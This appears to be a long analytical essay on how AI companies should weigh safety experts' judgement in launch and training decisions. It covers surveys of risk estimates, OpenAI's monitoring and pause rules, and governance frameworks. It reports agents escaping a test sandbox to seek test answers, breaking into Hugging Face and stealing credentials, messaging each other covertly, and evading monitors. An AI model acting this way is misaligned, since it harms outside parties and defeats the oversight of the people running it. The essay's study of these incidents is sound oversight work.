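The fifth row suggests a more general doubt. If skill needs feedback, and nobody has had feedback on a catastrophe caused by AI, then perhaps nobody's opinion about one deserves more weight than anyone else's. Tetlock's results seem to support this. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, but too far for a general claim, by arguing that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices. The nurses were also judging under uncertainty, and so were Tetlock's experts when they beat the undergraduates.

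The doubt is more serious for events that have never happened, but people can sometimes be expert even on those. Goldman mentions the first Moon landing. The engineers had to choose among countless possible sequences of steps, and they are very unlikely to have found the right one by luck. They could be expert because the landing was made up of parts they understood, such as orbits, engines and fuel, many of which they could test beforehand. Whether anyone can be expert on an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how far it can be broken down into parts that people understand and can test. A model's escape from a sandbox can be broken down fairly well, into network settings, permissions and known kinds of software fault. The alignment of a much more capable successor can hardly be broken down this way, because nobody has a well-tested rule for predicting its aims from those of the present model.

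A lack of experts on a catastrophe doesn't justify an executive's decision to launch, because the people who say the catastrophe won't happen aren't experts on it either.

The researcher may also have useful knowledge that falls short of a forecast. She may know how a test can mislead, for instance because the model can detect that it is being tested or because a question leaked into its training data. She may know that someone has already made the reassuring argument under discussion, and why it failed. Goldman calls someone an expert in a weak sense if they know the evidence and the arguments thoroughly, though they may still be wrong about the main question. Tetlock, who found that political experts forecast poorly, told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that they are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures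 and sketching options.

So the chief executive should take the researcher very seriously when she says that a test can't rule out hidden aims, and less seriously when she puts the chance of disaster at 30%. She may not notice where her expertise ends, since Kahneman and Klein found that professionals who are good at one task tend to become overconfident about related ones. He would do better to ask her for reasons than for odds. Klein's "premortem" is a way to ask a whole team for reasons. Its members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down why, and read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People apparently think of more criticisms when they assume the plan has failed. They also find it easier to object, which matters in a company that has already promised a date.

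### Checking the claim when nobody has a record

When nobody has a long enough track record, a company can put more effort into checking the claim than into ranking the people who make it. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for doing this. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures along with successes, keep a running list of what they don't know, and make each claim only as strong as its evidence. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. The code is meant to make claims easier for outsiders to inspect and dispute, but it wouldn't certify any system as safe.

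Navaie read ten alignment papers as a first measure of current practice. Nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie chose the criteria and did all the scoring, and with only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. A larger study with a second scorer is under way. In a separate trial on eight papers, the code's scoring scheme produced fairly consistent scores, with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. That suggests people can apply the scheme, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores are right more often.

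If the larger study confirms the finding, agreement in the published research has the same weakness as agreement among colleagues, because few of the people who agree will have repeated the work. A full hostile replication could take months, but the launch is on the 14th. The chief executive could instead give the researcher's several hundred records to a few people who don't know her conclusion and ask them to mark anything suspicious. If they pick out the same passages, that should persuade him more than a letter of support from her whole team.

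## What AI safety experts disagree about, and why

Suppose those readers do pick out the same passages, and the researcher and the evaluator agree on which parts of the model's reasoning look odd. They may still disagree about the launch. The researcher might expect the odd reasoning to get worse in the next model, while the evaluator doesn't. Or they might share that forecast, but she thinks the company has to show that the model is safe, and the evaluator thinks she has to show that it isn't. Reading more records could help them agree on a forecast, but not on who has to prove what.

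### Does alignment research have a paradigm?

Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of evidence. The term goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science has a paradigm, an achievement so widely admired that scientists take their problems and their idea of a good solution from it. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools start from different foundations and talk past one another. One of Kuhn's examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters thought attraction was the basic effect, others gave repulsion equal standing, and others cared most about conduction. They did many good experiments but disagreed about which results a theory had to explain, until Benjamin Franklin's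 work gave most of them a common starting point.

Alignment researchers seem to disagree about the problems in their field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of the field's best-known story, in which an AI system with the wrong aims takes control from humans, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. When asked what mistakes the field had made, some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading companies, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. The interviews are now old, and the counts are minimums because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone.

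Outsiders most often ask safety experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it, so each estimate reflects one person's judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

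Experts also disagree about standards of evidence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) borrows the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from faults in existing systems, especially those likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems. They may therefore consider a current model's good behaviour almost irrelevant, while people who take the engineering approach may think the same about an argument that no experiment supports.

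Some work around alignment has much more settled methods, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer. Evaluators can also count what a model does without permission. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Two people who read the same logs can agree that a model tried to open a fake account, but they have no agreed way to infer the model's aims from such actions. Kuhn's description fits the central question of a model's aims well, but it fits the testing of specific abilities rather badly.

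People on either side of the debate can support their case by calling the field immature, because researchers in an immature field can't assure anyone that the models are safe or prove that they are dangerous.

### What the surveys measure

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016. For the fourth round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 replies. The results did not come out until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave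 a chance of 10% or more.

Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, estimated the possible effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which covers the previous round. In that round, about 40% of respondents put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, their true share would be about 20%. The same assumption would reduce the new 51% to about 26%, so about a quarter of AI researchers would still put the chance that high.

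The wording of a question can matter even more. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the survey report doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

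Other panels give different estimates, partly because they ask about different outcomes. An MIT study published in June 2026 took 272 experts through three anonymous rounds in which they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run a tournament that produced an estimate of roughly 3% for AI wiping out humanity by 2100. In late spring 2026 the Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg concluded from the Institute's polling that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly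 high, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of AI risk differ so much, and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can control, and the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 for the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. For the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. The two clusters look a little like the schools of an immature science, which Kuhn wrote have something like paradigms of their own.

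Only 21% of respondents to Field's survey knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call AI's risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

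The data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field then asked respondents to read a short passage, usually a warning about technological risk, and their opinions barely changed. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field took part.

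### Four kinds of disagreement

Some experts disagree about facts, including what will happen in the future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do. More evidence should eventually settle the question, and researchers can already measure how much AI speeds up their own work.

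Evidence may take a long time to settle these disagreements. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 participants. The concerned group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other. But the concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%, so much of their dispute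 was probably about timing.

Experts can also agree on a test's result but disagree about what it shows. GPT-6 Astra performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Suppose that a company's monitors flag half as many bad actions by a new model as by the old one. One expert might conclude that the new model misbehaves half as often, and another that it misbehaves as often as before but hides half of it. The count fits both explanations, but a technically skilled researcher may be able to design a further test whose result would differ depending on which is right.

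Technical expertise helps less when the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, so doubt counted against the launch. Axios reported that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour. The companies had different models and different evidence, so they may have disagreed about facts too. Suppose everyone accepts a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. The company would have to delay the release if it had to show that the model was under the threshold, but it could go ahead if objectors had to show that the model was over it. Experts can say how often such tests miss a dangerous ability, and that should influence which rule is chosen, but the test results alone don't determine the choice.

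People who agree on a probability may still disagree about whether to accept the risk. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, with no time limit. Yet 34% of respondents were most optimistic about a faster pace of development, 34% about a slower pace and 29% about the present pace. Some of those who favored a faster pace presumably expected large benefits, such as new medicines, and thought them worth the danger.

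Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger did not resign, and the two may also disagree about the factual question of whether staying helps. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose own estimate is at least 10%, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

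Alignment researchers know more than most people about how a model might hide its aims, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept in exchange for a cancer drug.

In the launch meeting, the researcher's advice not to launch and the evaluator's advice to launch each combine a forecast, an interpretation of some records, a view about who bears the burden of proof, and a limit on acceptable risk. The chief executive can ask each of them for these parts separately, because his reasons for deferring to them on the records don't extend to how much risk to accept. He can also ask what result would change their minds, and if no conceivable result would, their disagreement is probably not about the model.

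### Disagreement inside the companies

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do. Many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Coxon's resignation made the argument public. Employees then urged their executives to pause development, some under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down.

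Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race". If he is right, better experiments would be more useful to an objector at OpenAI, who has to persuade colleagues that the danger is real, than to one at Anthropic, who has to persuade colleagues that racing is the wrong response to it.

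By November the disagreement extended to the strongest unreleased models, the subject of Mills's report for Axios. Staff mainly disagreed about whether existing safety methods would keep working as models became more capable, according to Inc. Russia. Some researchers expected technical solutions to keep the next generation under control, while others feared that models more intelligent than people would deceive them. "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully," one researcher told Axios. Some sources described tests in which models had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

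This disagreement is mainly about facts, but outsiders can't examine the models, and some of Mills's anonymous sources may only have heard about the tests from a colleague. The companies have at least acted on some of the concerns. Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

Estimates that researchers give under their own names differ widely, even among people who have worked for the same company. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nanda's "at least 10%" doesn't strictly contradict Irving's 50%. These figures also don't show how hard the researchers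 think alignment is. Someone could think it is fairly easy and still give a high number because they expect companies to rush it.

### Who stays and who answers

Agreement among a company's staff can grow without anyone changing their mind. Imagine a company with 100 alignment researchers, half of whom think its work is too dangerous. Each year 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others leave, and the company replaces nobody. After three years, about 17 worried researchers and 36 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from a half to about a third. If the company then hires people who are content to work there, the share falls further. The count also leaves out people who never joined because they thought the work was too dangerous.

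One example is William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024 and later criticised its attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). Holod's *СМИ* (2025) cites an Axios count of at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology by June 2025. Nobody has published a count of worried people who stayed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Motives can be mixed. An Anthropic researcher who announced his departure in February 2026 was leaving partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Companies can also dismiss people, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers.

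Selection works the other way within safety teams, since many people join them because they are worried. If everyone on such a team thinks the risk is high, that may mostly reflect who applied. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of three AI companies. It admits that it found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

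Surveys and interviews can also be unrepresentative. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it recruits from. McLean approached staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic organization, but none was available, and several of his interviewees criticised it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average before the talks.

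Agreement among the remaining staff that a model is safe is therefore weak evidence for the chief executive. Objections from people who have stayed deserve somewhat more weight, because they have already accepted a good deal of risk and have salaries and shares to lose by complaining. Some may keep quiet, so he can't take silence as agreement. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long avoided speaking publicly for fear of seeming alarmist.

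The chief executive could also ask former employees. They won't have seen the new model, but they may know whether colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier one. He may first have to release them from agreements not to disparage the company, which OpenAI, for example, used to ask departing employees to sign.

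## Urgent operational decisions and decisions to train or launch

The chief executive has time to ask former employees because the launch is still days away. If the same model broke out of its sandbox tonight, the engineer on call would have to decide within minutes or hours whether to stop it. Deference to expertise suits the engineer's operational decision much better than the chief executive's launch decision, and five features explain most of the difference.

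| Feature | Operational decision | Training or launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes or hours | Usually days or weeks |
| Speed of feedback | Usually hours or days | Often months, and sometimes never |
| Reversibility | Staff can restart a paused run | A company can withdraw a model but can't undo what people did with it |
| Agreement on the goal | Everyone on call wants the model to stay in its sandbox | People weigh safety, revenue, competition and public benefit differently |
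| Who bears the consequences | The company pays for an unnecessary stop | Customers, rivals and the public share the benefits and the harm |

Deference works on an aircraft carrier partly because feedback is fast and the crew shares a goal. Colleagues also tend to know which security engineers are good at investigating alarms, because they see the results every few weeks. People deciding whether to launch a model have much less fast feedback, agreement on goals, and evidence of whose judgment is good, even when the deadline is tight. If the company has promised a model for the 14th, the chief executive may have to decide in an afternoon but won't learn for months whether the decision was right.

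The table describes unnecessary stops. Failing to stop a model can cause permanent damage, including to people who had nothing to do with the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents (models that work through a task on their own using software tools) got out of the test environment and looked for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

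Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that staff then fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

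OpenAI's alarm came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after the break-in had ended, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

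Three weeks earlier, after a different alarm, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company has since conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The on-call staff were presumably the right people to ask, but the default was apparently to continue the test unless somebody could show a need to stop it.

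### A default instead of a verdict

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a rule that reverses this. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern.

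If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine that the alarm is false.

The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August the monitoring has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

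Suppose a security engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that an alarm is real, while the researcher running the experiment thinks the chance is 5%. They could argue all night about who understands the model better. But if a pause would prevent the harm, it is worth its cost whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds this ratio:

cost of the pause ÷ cost of the harm

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the pause, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1%. Both estimates are well above that, so both people should want to pause, even though one estimate is twelve times the other. They can find out who was right after the model has stopped.

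Now suppose that the same two people disagree by the same amount about whether to delay a large training run for several months, and that the loss from the delay would be 30% as large as the harm. Because this ratio lies between their estimates, one of them should favour the delay and the other should oppose it, so the company has to decide whose estimate to trust. A default can still settle who has the burden of proof, but the wrong default would now lead to a very large loss.

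The rule still requires judgement. A researcher who has waited weeks for an experiment may be too quick to accept a harmless explanation as conclusive. OpenAI's post also doesn't cover the case where two teams think an alarm is false and the third doesn't. The rule seems to imply that they should pause, since a false positive is hardly conclusive if one team seriously believes the alarm. A separate problem is that the teams may stop taking alarms seriously if they often pause for nothing.

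In July, there would have been time for half an hour of discussion. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring and found that it would have alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on the same incident that had prompted it to expand the monitoring. The test also shows only that somebody would have received an alert, as somebody did in June.

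### Two and a half hours in September

The rule was about a month old when it was needed on Sunday 20 September. At 09:50 that day, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system issued its highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, according to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*.

Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they could show that the alarm was false. Somebody stopped it by hand at 12:34, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

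Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, some of them may have assumed it was meant to continue. On an aircraft carrier, months of rehearsal would probably have exposed this misunderstanding before it mattered, and a written default is a poor substitute for that practice.

The 30-minute limit for disproving an alert applies only to alerts of the highest priority, so the rule also depends on the monitoring system recognizing a serious breach. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the system had not given all of them the expected severity. Sometimes an agent got out but didn't find the information it was looking for, and the system classified this as a failure to get out, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

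In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. Once someone cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to its model until the service returns, so the default again favours stopping, here without relying on anyone's judgement.

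CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction to stop arrives. In September, a control like this would have saved any time staff spent trying to shut the run down, but not the time they spent wondering whether they should. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitor, which is an AI model, can now order a stop without waiting for a person. That could have prevented the confusion over whether to stop the run. OpenAI has not published figures on how often anyone has used Control Room or how many stops were unnecessary, so outsiders can't yet tell how well it works.

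### Pauses that lasted weeks

OpenAI also made slower decisions after the July break-in. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, so that researchers could first train and test models on a smaller scale and gather more evidence of alignment. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

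OpenAI's August post says that "we" made these decisions and doesn't name a person or committee. The reasons it gives are the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's finding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The 2025 version of the framework requires such safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

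For Astra, a published rule specified what the company should do once its evaluators could not exclude the danger. OpenAI pointed to no comparable threshold for how much evidence of alignment the largest run would need, and said it needed an approach beyond its existing framework. Someone, presumably the company's leaders, must have judged on 28 August that the evidence was sufficient, but the August post had set no standard by which an outsider could check that judgment.

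The 11-day stop after the September breach rested on more concrete evidence, since OpenAI had confirmed the breach and its review had found similar cases. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. An engineer answering an alarm has no reason to think about other laboratories, but a longer pause can affect a company's competitive position. According to Infocom, OpenAI later cited this pause as an example of a safety decision that had put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

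Anthropic paused some training too, after its own models took unauthorized actions. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, according to Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. If so, the decision rested on other evidence, and the company's statement doesn't identify that evidence or who weighed it.

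Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses, which the two companies had announced by early September, as a direct result of an open letter about pacing AI development that both had endorsed. Public pressure may lead a company to a good decision, but it isn't evidence about a model. The announcements don't show whether safety staff persuaded the executives, the executives acted first, or both were responding to the news, so they are weak evidence that either company defers to expertise when it makes decisions about training.

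### When a stop becomes a strategy

It can be hard to tell where operational decisions end and training decisions begin. On 19 July OpenAI's responders began stopping one set of tests. By 23 July the company had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. The two-week pause also covered models that the company meant to sell. The first stop was plainly operational and the pause a training decision, but each step between them was a reasonable extension of the last.

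A stop remains an urgent operational decision as long as the alarm is still the reason for it, even if the investigation takes days. Once responders know what the model did and have closed the gap it used, they have done what they were on call to do. If the model stays off after that, the company is deciding how much evidence of safety it wants and how much delay it will accept. The engineer who was right to stop the run has no special claim to make that decision.

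A company can also make a large decision unintentionally through many small ones. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its suspended research jobs one at a time to determine which could safely resume. If it approved 200 jobs, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a serious escape, every approval would look reasonable, but the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Executives might never have accepted that risk if they had been asked to approve all 200 jobs together.

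In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a similar problem, in which each step a model takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one such model and rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions. Reviewers of research jobs need a similar safeguard, such as a limit on the total risk from all the jobs they have approved.

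Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses an AI agent. This could help if somebody also reads the safety cases as a set. OpenAI treated its largest training run as a separate decision, which is some protection against drift.

### Who may restart

On an aircraft carrier, the sailor who halts a landing doesn't decide when flying resumes. OpenAI had a rule about who should pause before it had publicly settled who could approve a restart. Its report on the July incident, published in late August, lists "approving restoration" among the decision rights that a new procedure for misalignment incidents would clarify.

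Deciding to restart an activity deserves at least as much care as deciding to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took the service offline. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realized that the agents were exchanging messages, so the repairs fixed only part of the problem.

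A doubt that nobody can dispel in half an hour is enough reason to stop, but a company needs a positive reason to think the danger has passed before it restarts. Part of that reason is technical. After the September breach, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access. Security engineers can quickly test whether each block works, and executives have little reason to overrule them.

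Establishing whether the next model will look for another way out is much harder. OpenAI decided not to resume training the September model and planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. Alignment researchers can report what those tests find, but the company must still decide how much risk to accept.

It helps to write down the conditions for restarting work before anyone is impatient to restart. Each team that Anthropic reassigned had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued more generally that companies that pause should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than fix the length of the pause in advance, according to Axios. Someone still has to judge whether a team has met the standard, and it shouldn't be a person whose launch date depends on the answer.

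## Who holds formal authority over training and launch at AI companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision to launch a model. A group of safety staff advises him, but he can decide without the group. Other companies divide these powers somewhat differently, and most publish much less about who can start, continue or restart a training run than about who can approve a launch.

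### OpenAI's path to a launch

If the hypothetical launch meeting took place at OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 would apply. The evaluator's test results would go into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report would describe the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as an internal, cross-functional group of its leaders.

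This group can make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it can first ask for deeper tests or an outside expert's opinion. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

The group can then recommend a launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or different launch conditions. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designee, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk and launch. The framework says the group can't "filibuster", so the chief executive doesn't have to wait for its review to finish.

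OpenAI's chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. The company says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, while reappointments preserve experience. But a member who wants another term must be reappointed by the person whose launch she may be advising against.

The alignment researcher has a weaker formal position than the evaluator. Her worry that the model hides its reasons falls under what the framework calls "Undermining Safeguards". If the model had reached the High or Critical level in cybersecurity, for example, the argument for its safeguards would have to show that they work despite any deceptive tendency she had found. In the invented case, no test result reached either level, so this requirement doesn't apply. The Safety Advisory Group can still read her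 records, because it reviews all relevant material, but the framework doesn't require anyone to answer her.

OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee sees how the process works and can demand reports. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for the decision.

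### Can OpenAI's board stop a launch?

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, but only the full board can reverse it. Other commitments give the committee more power. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. In October 2025, explaining why she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware's attorney general said the committee can require protections, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

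This could help the researcher, whose objection concerns a danger with no threshold. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it doesn't report to the chief executive. But it has to learn of her objection in time, and much of its information comes from the executives it oversees.

The Delaware statement mentions halting releases but not halting training runs. The committee might be able to stop a run as one of the protections it can require, and the full board can certainly overrule the chief executive. But without something like a launch date, directors have no obvious occasion to intervene in a training run.

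### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI adopted a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The risk of an accident that kills 200 people would therefore come under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

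The second framework creates no new decision-maker for launches and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details. It assigns legal responsibility for complying with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for complying with the EU's Code of Practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't specify whether the board can stop a launch in Europe. These assignments show which company a regulator would pursue, but not which manager approves a training run.

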